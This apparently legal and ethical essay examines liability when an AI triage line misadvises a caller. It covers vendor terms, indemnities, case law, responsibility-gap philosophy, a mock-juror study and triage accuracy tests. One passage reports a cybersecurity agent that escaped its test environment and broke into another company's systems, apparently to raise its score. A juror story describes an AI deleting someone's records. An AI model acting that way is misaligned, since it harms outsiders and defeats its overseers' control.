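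| Which claims against the developer does the customer cover? | Those about the customer's data, or about uses that break the usage policy | Those about the customer's applications or content, or about uses that break the agreement |

Neither company promises to pay if its model's advice injures someone. They could argue that injuries depend on how customers use the model, whereas copyright claims arise from training data that customers cannot inspect. But a model's tendency to miss an emergency may also come from its training, which customers cannot inspect either. Even OpenAI's copyright indemnity does not cover outputs that the customer has modified or combined with another company's products, as a triage application might well do.

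ConductAtlas reports that the later OpenAI agreement still limits recovery to a year's payments. In both companies' terms, the liability cap (the most one party can recover from the other) also protects the customer. But the cap does not apply to indemnities, and the customer's indemnity is the one that matters when a patient is injured.

A customer might recover less than the cap. Anthropic excludes liability for consequential and indirect losses of any amount, including lost profits and lost data. An application developer that had to compensate a hospital for a patient's claim would probably have to argue that the payment was not an indirect loss. It would also have to show that Anthropic broke a promise or a duty, and Anthropic supplies its outputs "as is".

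Google's cloud terms went further in 2025, barring customers from using its generative AI for clinical purposes but allowing them to use it for scheduling and other administrative work. A triage developer that accepted those terms could hardly say later that Google had approved its product.

OpenAI's *Business Terms*, an earlier text, required customers to evaluate outputs "including by utilizing human review as appropriate". The May 2025 agreement dropped those words and made the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs". The change probably made little legal difference, since the customer was responsible either way, but developers reading the later text would find no reminder that a person might need to review the outputs.

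### Customers' responsibility for agents

OpenAI repeated the reminder for agents in 2026. A section on "dots", its name for its autonomous agents, first appeared in the Service terms around 30 September, according to ConductAtlas. Under it, the customer decides what access, authority and instructions to give an agent, and is responsible for the actions it takes and the content it shares on the customer's behalf. The customer must also provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting limits and reviewing what the agent does and writes.

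This standard resembles how a manager supervises a new employee. It seems reasonable for an agent that books travel, but it is harder to apply to one that talks to patients. A hospital could set limits in advance, but it could review the conversations only by having someone listen to them, which is the work it bought the product to avoid. Because the standard rises with the consequences, it also requires the most oversight in the jobs where replacing staff saves the most money.

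The section covers dots and related features, so it may not apply to a voice application that a small company built directly on a model, but the general clause about outputs would have much the same effect. Anthropic likewise makes customers responsible for what their agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, concludes that a company cannot excuse itself by saying that the agent acted on its own initiative.

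OpenAI has separate rules for ChatGPT for Healthcare, a version for medical organisations. Users must verify its answers and use their own professional judgment "without relying primarily or solely on the output". They may not use it to analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. These conditions closely follow the FDA's criteria for software that is not a medical device, and OpenAI presumably wrote them with those criteria in mind.

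In the same document, OpenAI says it does not intend its services for diagnosing or treating any illness. A hospital's lawyer could fairly argue that a doctor would use a product OpenAI supplies for "decision-making about a patient" to do just that. The disclaimer has more force against the developer of the night line, which bought access to a general model and decided on its own to use it for medicine.

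### Anthropic's rule for high-risk uses

Anthropic comes closest to requiring an experienced professional's judgment by contract. Its policy lists eleven high-risk areas, including medicine, credit, employment and housing. Before a customer passes on a recommendation in one of these areas, a qualified person must "meaningfully" review it and have the authority to change it. The reviewer needs the training or experience to evaluate the output, and a licence if the law requires one for that work. The customer must also tell the person receiving the advice that AI helped produce it, but need not name Claude.

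The list's medical entry covers interpreting someone's symptoms to triage them, and its entry on access to health care covers setting triage priority. The night line would therefore have broken the policy if its developer had built it on Claude, because the application advised the woman before any nurse had seen the advice.

A tool for hospital staff used to be a harder case. The earlier policy required review by a "qualified professional", according to one ConductAtlas record, but only for "specific consumer-facing use cases", according to another. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (August 2025) explained that the requirements covered outputs that reach consumers, not interactions between businesses.

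Suppose a company sold a hospital a tool that ranked waiting callers on a nurse's screen. Because the customer was another business and only an employee saw the output, the company could reasonably have concluded that the requirements did not apply. But a caller ranked last would have waited just as long as if the tool had spoken to her. The distinction made sense for software that drafts a sales report for another firm, but it left out tools whose users make decisions about other people.

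The November 2026 requirements contain no such limit. They apply to anyone who uses Claude to make a high-risk recommendation, so they now cover the staff tool. The nurse can be the qualified reviewer, but only if the nurse has time to review the ranking and is allowed to change it. The hospital must also tell callers that AI helped set their place in the queue. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications, and Cornelißen reports that Anthropic says the duties in high-risk areas are the same as before. For staff tools, that is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic wrote in 2025.

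There is some room for argument over the exception for a model that follows a fixed rule and "exercises no judgment about the individual". A developer might say that its application only reads out a protocol's questions and follows the branches, as call handlers do with NHS Pathways. But the woman answered no when the application asked about her breathing, and someone or something had to decide whether to believe her. Internal summaries are also exempt from the requirements, so a tool that summarised her call for a nurse would need no further review, even if the summary left out how she sounded.

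The policy adds that the reviewer "remains responsible for the accuracy and appropriateness of what is delivered or decided". This sentence cannot make a nurse liable to a patient, since neither is a party to Anthropic's contract. A hospital or developer could still use it to blame the nurse. British doctors' fear of becoming a "liability sink" applies to nurses too, especially if the hospital allows them only a minute per call.

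None of the eleven areas covers ordinary code review or content moderation. A software firm or platform that uses Claude for this work can therefore dismiss its reviewers without breaking the rule on qualified review.

### Who would notice a breach?

Anthropic monitors how customers use its models. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that since November the company has reserved the right to act when it suspects a violation, whereas the previous text required it to learn of one. It can warn a customer, limit their access or cut them off. Customers must also cooperate with reasonable requests for information about how they use the service.

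Anthropic's systems would show a caller's symptoms and the model's advice, but not whether a nurse at the hospital reviewed the advice before the caller received it. Timing might reveal that, since no nurse could have reviewed the advice if the caller replied two seconds after the model produced it. Anthropic could look for such patterns, but it would have to search a vast number of ordinary conversations and then act against a paying customer.

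OpenAI would not necessarily examine the application before launch either. Since 20 November 2026 it has required approval for services that give other people direct access to its models. A triage product normally builds a model into its own features, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) explains that an application does not need approval on that ground alone.

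The hospital knows that it sent the nurses home, and the application developer can probably see from its logs that nobody approves the advice. Neither has much reason to tell the model developer, because both would lose the service. The patient does not know which model answered her. The breach will most likely be discovered after an injury, when the model developer's lawyers look for a reason to make its customer pay. If nobody checks the safeguard until then, it will do more to shift the cost of injuries than to protect callers.

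The threat of being cut off could make some customers careful, since a hospital whose phone line stopped overnight would be in serious trouble. But a model developer might hesitate to carry out the threat, because if the hospital has no nurses left to answer the phone, cutting off the application could hurt the people the policy is meant to protect.

### Following a $3 million award

Suppose the woman wins $3 million from the hospital. The hospital pays the application developer $240,000 a year, and their contract caps the developer's liability at that amount. The application developer pays the model developer $40,000 a year, and their contract caps the model developer's liability at that amount too. The hospital can recover at most $240,000, or 8% of the award, and bears the other $2.76 million. If the application developer then recovers the full $40,000 from the model developer, it loses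 $200,000, which is all it kept from this hospital's fees that year before paying its staff.

She could also sue the application developer. She never agreed to its cap, so a court could order it to pay her the whole $3 million. Under its own contract, it could recover at most $40,000 of that from the model developer. Unless the hospital had to contribute, the application developer would lose $2.96 million on a product that earns $240,000 a year.

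The indemnities make the application developer's position worse. Suppose a court holds all three liable and assigns 60% of the responsibility to the hospital, 30% to the application developer and 10% to the model developer. English law lets companies limit contribution claims between themselves by an express term, so the hospital can still recover only $240,000 from the application developer. But the hospital has no contract with the model developer, so it can claim that company's full $300,000 share. The model developer then demands the $300,000 from the application developer under its indemnity, because no nurse reviewed the advice.

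| What happens | Hospital finally bears | Application developer finally bears | Model developer finally bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital pays the award and both caps apply in full | $2,760,000 | $200,000 | $40,000 |
| The patient recovers everything from the application developer | $0 | $2,960,000 | $40,000 |
| A court divides the loss and no contract changes the shares | $1,800,000 | $900,000 | $300,000 |
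| A court divides the loss, and the hospital's cap and the model developer's indemnity apply | $2,460,000 | $540,000 | $0 |
| The same, but the hospital had refused the cap | $1,800,000 | $1,200,000 | $0 |

The last two rows assume that the application developer recovers nothing under its contract with the model developer, because it broke the usage policy.

The application developer has less bargaining power than the companies on either side of it. A large hospital group can insist on a higher liability cap or none, and a small developer that needs the sale will probably agree. The model developer will not change its standard terms for a customer worth $40,000 a year. The application developer must therefore use its own money to cover any promise it makes to the hospital.

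Under Anthropic's terms, the customer must cover claims about uses that break the usage policy, even if the customer's own users broke it. An application developer whose manual required a nurse on every call could still have to indemnify Anthropic because the hospital ignored the manual. The indemnity does not apply to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, violation of law or breach of the agreement. Ordinary carelessness by Anthropic is less clearly an exception. OpenAI's May 2025 indemnity covers claims related to the customer's application whether or not anyone broke a rule.

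An indemnity protects its holder only if the company that gave it can pay. If the application developer went bankrupt, the model developer would probably have to bear its $300,000 share itself. A model developer worried about that risk might prefer customers who carry enough insurance.

### The patient signed nothing

Coase's argument assumes that everyone with something at stake can join the bargain, but the caller cannot. The hospital and its suppliers will therefore count only the harm they expect to pay for. If the application seriously injures ten callers a year and only two of them sue successfully, they will bargain over the cost of two injuries. They might rationally agree not to buy a safeguard that would be worth buying if they had to pay for all ten.

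The terms cannot reduce what she may claim from any of them either. EU law bars makers from contracting out of product liability to an injured person, and elsewhere a liability cap binds only the parties that accepted it. A hospital might try to make her a party by playing a recorded waiver before the call. The California Supreme Court rejected a similar waiver in *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), where a charity hospital had made a patient sign away any negligence claim as a condition of admission. The court reasoned that people who need treatment are in no position to bargain, and much the same is true of someone calling with chest pain at eleven at night.

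A supporter of contract can accept all this and still defend the caps. Tort law would determine what the patient gets, and contracts would determine only how the companies share the cost. This works if at least one company that must pay her has enough money, and if the company that could have prevented the injury bears enough of the cost to have a reason to prevent the next one. In the example, the hospital can probably pay. But if the fault was in the model, the company that can fix it bears between nothing and $40,000 under the standard terms.

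Reputation may give a model developer a stronger reason to fix the fault than the cap does, because a widely reported injury could cost it far more than $40,000 in lost hospital business. But customers have to find out that the model was at fault. Anthropic sends disputes about its commercial terms to arbitration, and OpenAI's 2025 agreement does the same. Arbitration is normally private, so other hospitals may never hear what went wrong.

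### Who can negotiate

OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it typically relies on custom contracts to work with a partner as large as SpaceX. A national health service might also get one, but a four-person company that makes a triage application will normally click to accept the standard terms.

Even a custom contract may not protect a customer that depends on one supplier. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor, a popular AI coding tool, because it did not trust Cursor's new owner to keep to its terms. The proposed end date was 12 November, 76 days later, which OpenAI called the maximum notice the contract provided. Under Anthropic's standard terms, either party may end the contract without giving a reason, and Anthropic needs to give only 30 days' notice. A programmer can switch to another model in an afternoon,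 but a hospital would have to test a new one on its callers' medical complaints or hire back its nurses.

Anthropic can also change its commercial terms on 30 days' notice. A customer that dislikes the change can leave, but it cannot keep the old terms for future use. Under another clause, neither side counts as the drafter. Courts often read an unclear term against the party that wrote it, so the customer loses that small advantage even though it wrote none of the terms.

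Small buyers may struggle to find a better contract by shopping around. In figures that Stanford's CodeX centre for legal technology published in 2025, 88% of AI vendors capped their liability and only 17% promised full compliance with regulations. When nearly every seller insists on a cap, a buyer can learn little about a particular seller from its cap. Similar terms weaken the claim that each hospital has struck a bargain suited to its own use. They do not prove that sellers abuse their power, since all sellers face risks that they find hard to price.

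### When a court may refuse to enforce a cap

Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a company in England generally cannot rely on a liability cap in its standard terms, even against another business, unless the cap is reasonable. The court considers each side's bargaining power, the resources the company had to meet the liability, and whether it could have insured against it.

In the best-known example, *George Mitchell v Finney Lock Seeds* (1983), a farmer paid about £200 for winter cabbage seed that was the wrong variety and lost a crop worth about £61,000. The seller's terms limited its liability to the price of the seed. The House of Lords applied a similar test from an earlier statute and refused to enforce the limit, partly because the seller could have insured without raising its prices much. A hospital that could recover only 8% of its loss would want to make the same argument.

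A challenge to the cap might not succeed. A hospital has lawyers and can insure, while a small developer has few resources and may find insurance expensive, so the court could well think the cap reasonable. The 1977 Act also forbids companies to exclude liability for death or injury caused by negligence. But in *Thompson v Lohan* (1987), the Court of Appeal held that this rule protects the victim and does not stop companies from agreeing which of them will finally pay.

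A challenge to the model developer's cap on liability would be stronger on the facts, because a large company imposed the cap on a small one and could easily afford to pay more. But an English application developer that uses Anthropic's standard terms has agreed to Irish law and an arbitrator in Dublin, so it may never get to make that challenge under the English statute.

American courts are generally more willing to enforce liability caps between businesses. But in California, whose law governs Anthropic's contracts outside Europe, the state supreme court decided in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025) that a company cannot use a contract to limit damages for wilful injury. A model developer would therefore lose its cap if it deliberately harmed a customer, but would probably keep it if it had only tested its model badly.

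### Where contract works better

Contract suits code review much better than triage, because the firm that buys the reviewing tool usually suffers the first loss. The firm can compare the tool's price with the damage a missed security hole would do, keep an engineer on the riskiest changes and insure the rest. A bad choice mostly hurts the firm and customers who have their own contracts with it.

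The caps still matter. Suppose the firm pays $40,000 a year for a model to check its code, and a missed flaw destroys data worth $2 million. Anthropic's terms exclude liability for lost data, so the firm might recover nothing. A firm that knew this could reasonably decide that the tool was worth the risk, but the people whose medical records it stored had no say in that decision.

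## The view that responsibility gets lost between the parties

The hospital, the application developer and the model developer can all truthfully say that nobody who worked for them decided to tell this caller to rest. Some philosophers and social scientists expect this to happen often when software takes over human judgment. They think the nurse's responsibility may disappear, or may fall on a person who had little power over what happened.

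Many lawyers disagree, including the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which denies that English law leaves a gap. But they mostly mean that an injured person can find somebody to sue.

### Many hands

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in 1996 that accountability was eroding as computers took over important work. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, restates the argument and applies it to machine learning. On this account, people are accountable when they step forward to answer for harm they caused by doing something wrong. When software replaces staff, the people who used to answer for the work leave. Some of those who remain may not know whether they were at fault, and others may prefer not to find out.

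Nissenbaum described four obstacles to accountability, and the best known is the problem of many hands. The phrase goes back at least to a 1980 article by Dennis Thompson on public officials, which *The Problem of Many Hands* cites. In software, no single person at a company makes every decision about a product. Different teams write different parts, often using code from outside. The finished program relies on other programs, and all of them rely on hardware that can fail too.

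On the night line, a product manager may have decided to send the model only a transcript of each call. An engineer at the model developer may have chosen training data with few heart attack cases. The hospital's phone system may have cut out a caller's faint breathing. The advice to rest is the most visible cause of the injury, but no person made a decision when the model gave it.

Cooper and colleagues think that pre-trained models have made the problem worse. Many people make such a model, and another company then builds it into a product for a narrower purpose than its makers had in mind. If the makers did not say clearly what the model was for, they may share the blame. But Cooper and colleagues treat tracing the source of a harm as a solvable technical problem.

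That seems right for most of what could have gone wrong on the night line, since logs and test results could show whether the model ever received the sound of the woman's breathing, but somebody has to check them. If the hospital must pay no matter which company failed, its insurer may settle before anyone finds the cause, and the next caller would face the same fault. Dividing the work among many parties is therefore a greater obstacle to explaining and preventing failures than to compensating the people they harm.

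Nissenbaum also objected to programmers treating bugs as a natural hazard for which nobody was to blame. Cooper and colleagues find this excuse more plausible for AI, because a model that works as intended still makes mistakes. They imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. If it reads 10,000 images, it will get about 600 wrong, and its developer can say it expected about that many. But a developer that expected 600 wrong diagnoses knew about the risk before the system harmed anyone, and a regulator can ask why it thought 94% was good enough.

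### A machine that nobody controls

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that there can be cases in which no one is to blame. The argument starts with ordinary machines, for which the operating manual settles who is responsible. If a machine behaves as the manual describes, the operator is responsible for the consequences, and if it does not, the manufacturer is. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. If it burns normally and sets fire to the house, the owner is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is.

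Matthias thinks that this arrangement breaks down for machines that learn. The argument has four premises:

1. It is just to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose a different course.
2. The makers of a learning machine lack that control. They cannot read what a neural network has learned, and the machine may go on changing after they have sold it.
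3. The operators lack it too, because the machine is too fast for them, has better information than they do, or would cost too much to supervise.
4. Society cannot do without such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

Matthias concludes that for a growing number of harms it would be unjust to blame anyone. He mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, so his conclusion covers liability as well as blame. *Moral responsibility and autonomous technologies*, a chapter on whether this responsibility gap exists, names Matthias and Robert Sparrow as the main philosophers who think it does.

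One of Matthias's examples is close to triage. Researchers built a system that looks for lung cancer cells in microscope images, for use in places without an experienced pathologist. They designed it to miss cancer very rarely, which meant more false alarms. A healthy patient told they have cancer may suffer badly, but the programmers chose the less dangerous kind of mistake and could hardly have done better. Matthias rejects the suggestion that an expert should check each diagnosis, because the system is meant for places without one.

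This argument fits the night line less well. The hospital had nurses and dismissed them to save money, so it cannot claim that supervision was impossible or that only a machine could answer the phone. The point about machines changing as they work is also weaker here, since a language model's internal settings usually stay fixed between updates. But Matthias's claim that nobody can fully read what a network has learned is still largely true.

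### Answering for the decision to deploy

Critics mostly reject the premise about control. They can accept that nobody could have predicted this particular piece of advice, but they deny that responsibility requires such a prediction. The people who chose to put an unpredictable system on a hospital's phone line can explain and defend that choice like any other. Someone who lets a bad-tempered dog loose in a playground is answerable if it bites a child, even though they do not control which child.

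*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) develops this reply in detail. People make deliberate choices at every stage of an AI system's life. They set the goal that training will optimise, select the data, decide where to deploy the system and with what safeguards, write the prompts, and monitor for harm afterwards or fail to. Hilbert would trace these choices and grade each party's responsibility by how specific its intention was and how foreseeable the result was.

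Hilbert acknowledges that the systems are unpredictable. A full-length prompt to GPT-4, an OpenAI model since withdrawn, could be written in about 10 to the power of 640,000 ways, so nobody could have tested more than a tiny fraction of them. One of Hilbert's examples is a cybersecurity agent that escaped its test environment and broke into another company's systems, apparently to get a better score. Nobody had told it to do that, but the people running the test had switched off its safety classifiers to measure what it could do.

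Matthias anticipated part of this reply. In a footnote, he concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a risky kind of lift without advertising the danger, but he calls this a different point. In another, he dismisses statistics, because knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly does not guarantee that a given lift will. For an injured patient, though, the manufacturer's decision to sell is part of the same point. A hospital that knows its application will misjudge about eight in every 1,000 urgent calls cannot predict which ones, but it can decide whether that rate is acceptable and whether a nurse should listen in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains that it makes no sense to blame people for an accident they could not have avoided by acting differently. By that test, the hospital can fairly be blamed, because it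 could have kept a nurse on the line.

The reply proves less than Hilbert's title suggests, because an intentional choice need not be wrong. Suppose a hospital's nurses misjudged 20 in every 1,000 urgent calls. After good independent trials, the hospital installs an application that misjudges eight, and one of those eight callers dies. The hospital can explain its decision and would reasonably make it again. Although somebody answers for the death, nobody deserves blame for it. Some of the nurses' 20 mistakes would have been careless, so some families would have had a person to blame, and now none do. That loss is real, but the application makes 12 fewer mistakes per 1,000 urgent calls, and few people would bring those mistakes back to have someone to blame.

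Matthias's argument therefore mainly concerns whether anyone can fairly be held responsible for a harm. It has little force against strict liability, which does not depend on blame. Hilbert concedes that other problems remain, including how to divide responsibility among many contributors, how to prove fault inside a model that nobody can read, and what to do about harms that appear only after deployment.

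### The nearest human takes the blame

Responsibility can also go to the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. The crumple zone protects the driver, whereas the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation. Elish offers the idea as an addition to Nissenbaum's, since it describes what happens to a person nearby when accountability fails.

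In 2009 an Air France flight from Rio de Janeiro crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and left the crew to fly. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft that required them to watch a computer more than to fly. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The plane's angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading and stopped the stall warning, which came back whenever a pilot began to correct the mistake. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and was replacing them, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

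Elish finds the same pattern in a 2018 crash in Arizona, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber's system disabled the automatic braking that Volvo had built into the car. The safety driver, who was there to take over in an emergency, had been looking down. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Uber quickly settled with members of the woman's family, and prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver, the only party held criminally responsible, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

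The operator does not always take the blame. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The technicians could not have known, since the machine indicated it had delivered no dose. By the time the press reported the accidents, investigators had spent months on them and traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that operators are most at risk of blame after a sudden, widely reported accident in which they seem to have had a chance to step in.

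This evidence comes from a few well-chosen accidents and their news coverage, so we cannot infer from it how common the pattern is. Elish also says that the article concerns public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. The article is relevant to who has to answer for a failure, and indirectly to prevention, because an organisation that blames its operator has less reason to redesign the system.

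If the hospital had kept one nurse to approve hundreds of calls a night, that nurse would have been an obvious crumple zone. The night line had no nurse, so the nearest human was the caller, who had said she was not short of breath. Elish describes a similar possibility in the case of Google's self-driving test cars, which other drivers kept hitting from behind. Those drivers took the blame, although the cars may have been driving unexpectedly.

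### What mock jurors did with the AI's share

In a November 2026 experiment, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues tested whom people blame instead when they want to blame an AI but the law does not let them. They recruited 199 Americans online to act as jurors and registered their plan in advance. Each participant read two of four stories about an accident that cost the victim $100,000. In every story, the victim sued both the person who had used the AI and the company that had built it and offered it to the public.

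| Story | What happened | Answers that gave the AI some fault |
|---|---|---|
| Fake kidnapping | A fan made recordings that imitated an influencer's voice, and a scammer used one to trick the influencer's husband | 15.6% |
| Weight-loss plan | A man with a kidney condition ignored the AI's advice to see a doctor and fasted at a friend's suggestion | 9.5% |
| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel, and the AI later reproduced parts of it for strangers | 39.6% |
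| Data loss | A restaurant owner asked an AI to fix a slow website, and it deleted a neighbour's business records | 37.1% |

Participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company and the AI itself. The researchers then explained that the AI was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it. Of the 190 participants whose answers passed the attention checks for both stories, 69 (36%) had initially given the AI some fault in at least one. One participant gave the AI 65% for deleting the records without asking and saw no reason to blame the company separately. Nissenbaum had warned that people who have found a computer to blame stop looking for the humans behind it. The tendency had little to do with seeing AI as a mind, since participants who credited their own AI tools with more feeling or self-control were at most slightly more likely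 to blame the AI.

When participants could no longer assign responsibility to the AI, they often gave its share to someone other than the company. Three participants had first divided responsibility for the leaked manuscript the same way: 10% to the author, 40% to the company, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI. One moved all 15 points to the company. Another scaled up the remaining shares in proportion, to 12%, 47% and 41%. The third raised the author's share to 25% and the editor's to 45%, and cut the company's to 30%.

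How common such shifts were depends on how one counts them. If the company should have absorbed the AI's whole share, blame shifted to the victim or the user in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, or 73%. If it's acceptable to increase everyone's share in proportion, blame shifted in only 26 of 95 answers, or 27%. The lower figure is better evidence that people moved blame away from the company, because the higher one assumes that the company should have taken it all, and Nguyen and colleagues do not commit to that.

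The effect on patients could be smaller than either figure suggests. By the researchers' numbers, victims received extra blame in 41% of these answers on the broad measure and 14% on the strict one. In the rest, only users did, and in these stories they were private individuals with perhaps little money. On the night line, the hospital is in roughly the user's position, and a patient loses little when blame moves to a hospital that can pay.

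The experiment has other limits. No story involves an employer that replaced its staff with a model. The closest is the one about the editor who let an AI give feedback on a friend's novel instead of reading it. The researchers also wrote every story so that the victim had helped to cause the loss, which made it easy to shift blame onto the victim. They combined the model's developer and the company selling the product, so the results cannot show how jurors would divide fault between the two. All the participants had a university degree, and they decided alone, without hearing lawyers or other jurors. The experiment also had no comparison group that answered twice with the AI still available, so some of the changes may have come from participants reconsidering their first answers.

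Even so, courts use these percentages to calculate damages, so the experiment is direct evidence of how a person could lose compensation without any juror intending it. It provides little evidence about whether anyone would explain the harm or prevent the next one.

### When the company most at fault cannot pay

The percentages matter most when one defendant is insolvent. Suppose the woman's loss is $3 million and she was not at fault. A jury assigns 60% of the fault to the application developer, 25% to the hospital and 15% to the model developer. The application developer, under pressure from its contracts with the other two, has gone bankrupt and pays nothing.

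Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault, and the patient bears the bankrupt company's share. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the whole sum from any defendant at fault, and that defendant must try to recover the others' shares. American states use both rules and several compromises.

| Rule | Hospital pays | Model developer pays | Patient receives |
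|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate liability | $750,000 | $450,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Joint liability | Up to $3,000,000 | Up to $3,000,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Joint liability only for a defendant with at least 51% of the fault | $750,000 | $450,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Proportionate liability, with the unpaid share divided among the solvent defendants | $1,875,000 | $1,125,000 | $3,000,000 |

The 51% threshold does not help her, because the only defendant above it has no money. A court would normally divide the unpaid share between the solvent defendants in their existing ratio, 25 to 15.

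A jury could reduce these sums by blaming the woman for answering no. If it shifted ten percentage points of fault from the application developer to her, she would receive $2.7 million under joint liability. Under proportionate liability she would still receive $1.2 million, because the application developer would not have paid its share anyway. But in the few states that still follow contributory negligence, such as Maryland, a claimant who is even slightly at fault normally receives nothing.

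If the hospital had employed the person who made the mistake, the patient would not have faced this problem. As Nguyen and colleagues explain, an employer generally has to cover an employee's whole share of the fault, even in a state with proportionate liability. In the Pennsylvania case *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), the jury found the employer 45% at fault and its employee 19%. The court combined these into 64%, which was enough to pass the state's 60% threshold for joint liability. If a court treated the application developer's fault as the hospital's in the same way, the hospital would owe 85%, or $2.55 million, and the model developer would owe the remaining $450,000. Without such a rule, replacing an employee with a product from a financially weak company can cost the patient $1.8 million, even though a jury has assigned fault for the whole loss.

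Joint liability is harder to defend when it applies to the model developer. The hospital chose the application developer and could have insisted that it carry insurance. The model developer may have known little about either of them, yet with 15% of the fault it could have to pay the entire $3 million. Dividing the unpaid share between the two solvent defendants seems fairer, since it pays the patient in full and limits the model developer's final share to $1.125 million.

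Nguyen and colleagues propose joint liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. Jurors who know the rule might invent a little fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid. In the last part of the experiment, the researchers taught some participants a rule with a threshold and showed them the payment each answer would produce. Only ten of 258 answers then crossed the threshold, compared with three of 131 among participants who had not learned the rule. One juror raised the company's share from 10% to exactly 51%, assuming it had promised to keep the manuscript safe, which the story did not say. Overall, the share of answers on the victim's side of the threshold rose by an estimated 3.9 percentage points, which gives the worry some support, though the effect looks small. The proposal would also not help victims who take on the AI's share of the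 blame themselves.

A Colorado statute of May 2026 addresses part of the problem. It replaces the state's earlier AI Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and covers claims under state anti-discrimination law about important decisions that automated technology materially influenced. According to Nguyen and colleagues, it divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. Each can therefore expect to answer for its own part in the decision, which gives both a reason to prevent mistakes. But this division does not by itself protect a claimant when one company is bankrupt, and in ordinary injury cases Colorado generally makes each defendant pay only its own share. The woman on the night line might be able to use the new rule, but only if she had evidence that the application discriminated against her, for example by misjudging callers with her accent.

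## Whether the maker can foresee and prevent the errors: medical triage

It is reasonable for a developer to owe a duty of care if it can find out how its product fails at a particular job and correct the fault. If the failures are unpredictable, or depend on things only the hospital knows, liability will cost the developer money without making callers any safer.

Supporters of makers' liability point out that a developer can run thousands of test calls before release and then learn from mistakes across all its customers, while a hospital sees only its own. Sceptics reply that nobody can list everything a sick person might say, so a product that passes its tests may still fail the next caller. Triage is a useful test of these claims because consumer products already do it without a nurse. OpenAI launched one of them, ChatGPT Health, on 7 January 2026, and within weeks reported that about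 40 million people a day were using it, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

### A test of ChatGPT Health

For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) began testing the product on invented patients two days after its launch. Clinicians wrote 30 cases from 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and the other with added findings such as blood results. The researchers varied the patient's race and sex, whether something made it hard to get care, and whether the patient passed on a misleading remark, such as a friend saying it was nothing serious. They tested 16 combinations for each of the 60 descriptions and collected 960 responses.

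ChatGPT Health had to assign each description one of four levels of urgency. Three physicians had independently decided the right level, using clinical guidelines. The table covers the half of the descriptions for which they accepted only one level.

| Correct advice | Descriptions | Responses | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
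| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

The mistakes in the first row were all over-cautious. ChatGPT Health sent none of those patients to an emergency department, so most would have lost only the time and cost of an unnecessary appointment. The mistakes in the last row were more serious. In 33 of 64 responses (52%), ChatGPT Health told someone with an emergency to see a doctor within a day or two. The woman on the night line received much the same mistaken advice, "Ring your doctor in the morning".

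The 52% comes from only four descriptions, covering an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In one explanation the model identified the patient's rising carbon dioxide, an early sign of failing breathing, but reasoned that it did not prove respiratory failure. In a separate test on stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, the model missed none of the emergencies in 128 responses. The study therefore does not establish how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general. It is better evidence of a particular weakness in judging patients whose condition is still getting worse.

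When the physicians had accepted two levels of urgency, misleading remarks raised the share of responses with changed advice from 3.3% to 13.3%, although nearly all of the new advice was still acceptable. Race and sex made no significant difference, but the study was too small to rule out a difference.

The suicide alerts did worse. ChatGPT Health can show a banner with a crisis line number. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms, and in none of the 16 when it also contained normal blood results. Only four of 14 descriptions of suicidal thoughts triggered it. This failure is easier to blame on the maker than the missed asthma, because normal blood results don't show whether someone is safe from suicide. OpenAI could have found the inconsistency by sending the same message with and without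 the blood results.

### How much the multiple-choice format mattered

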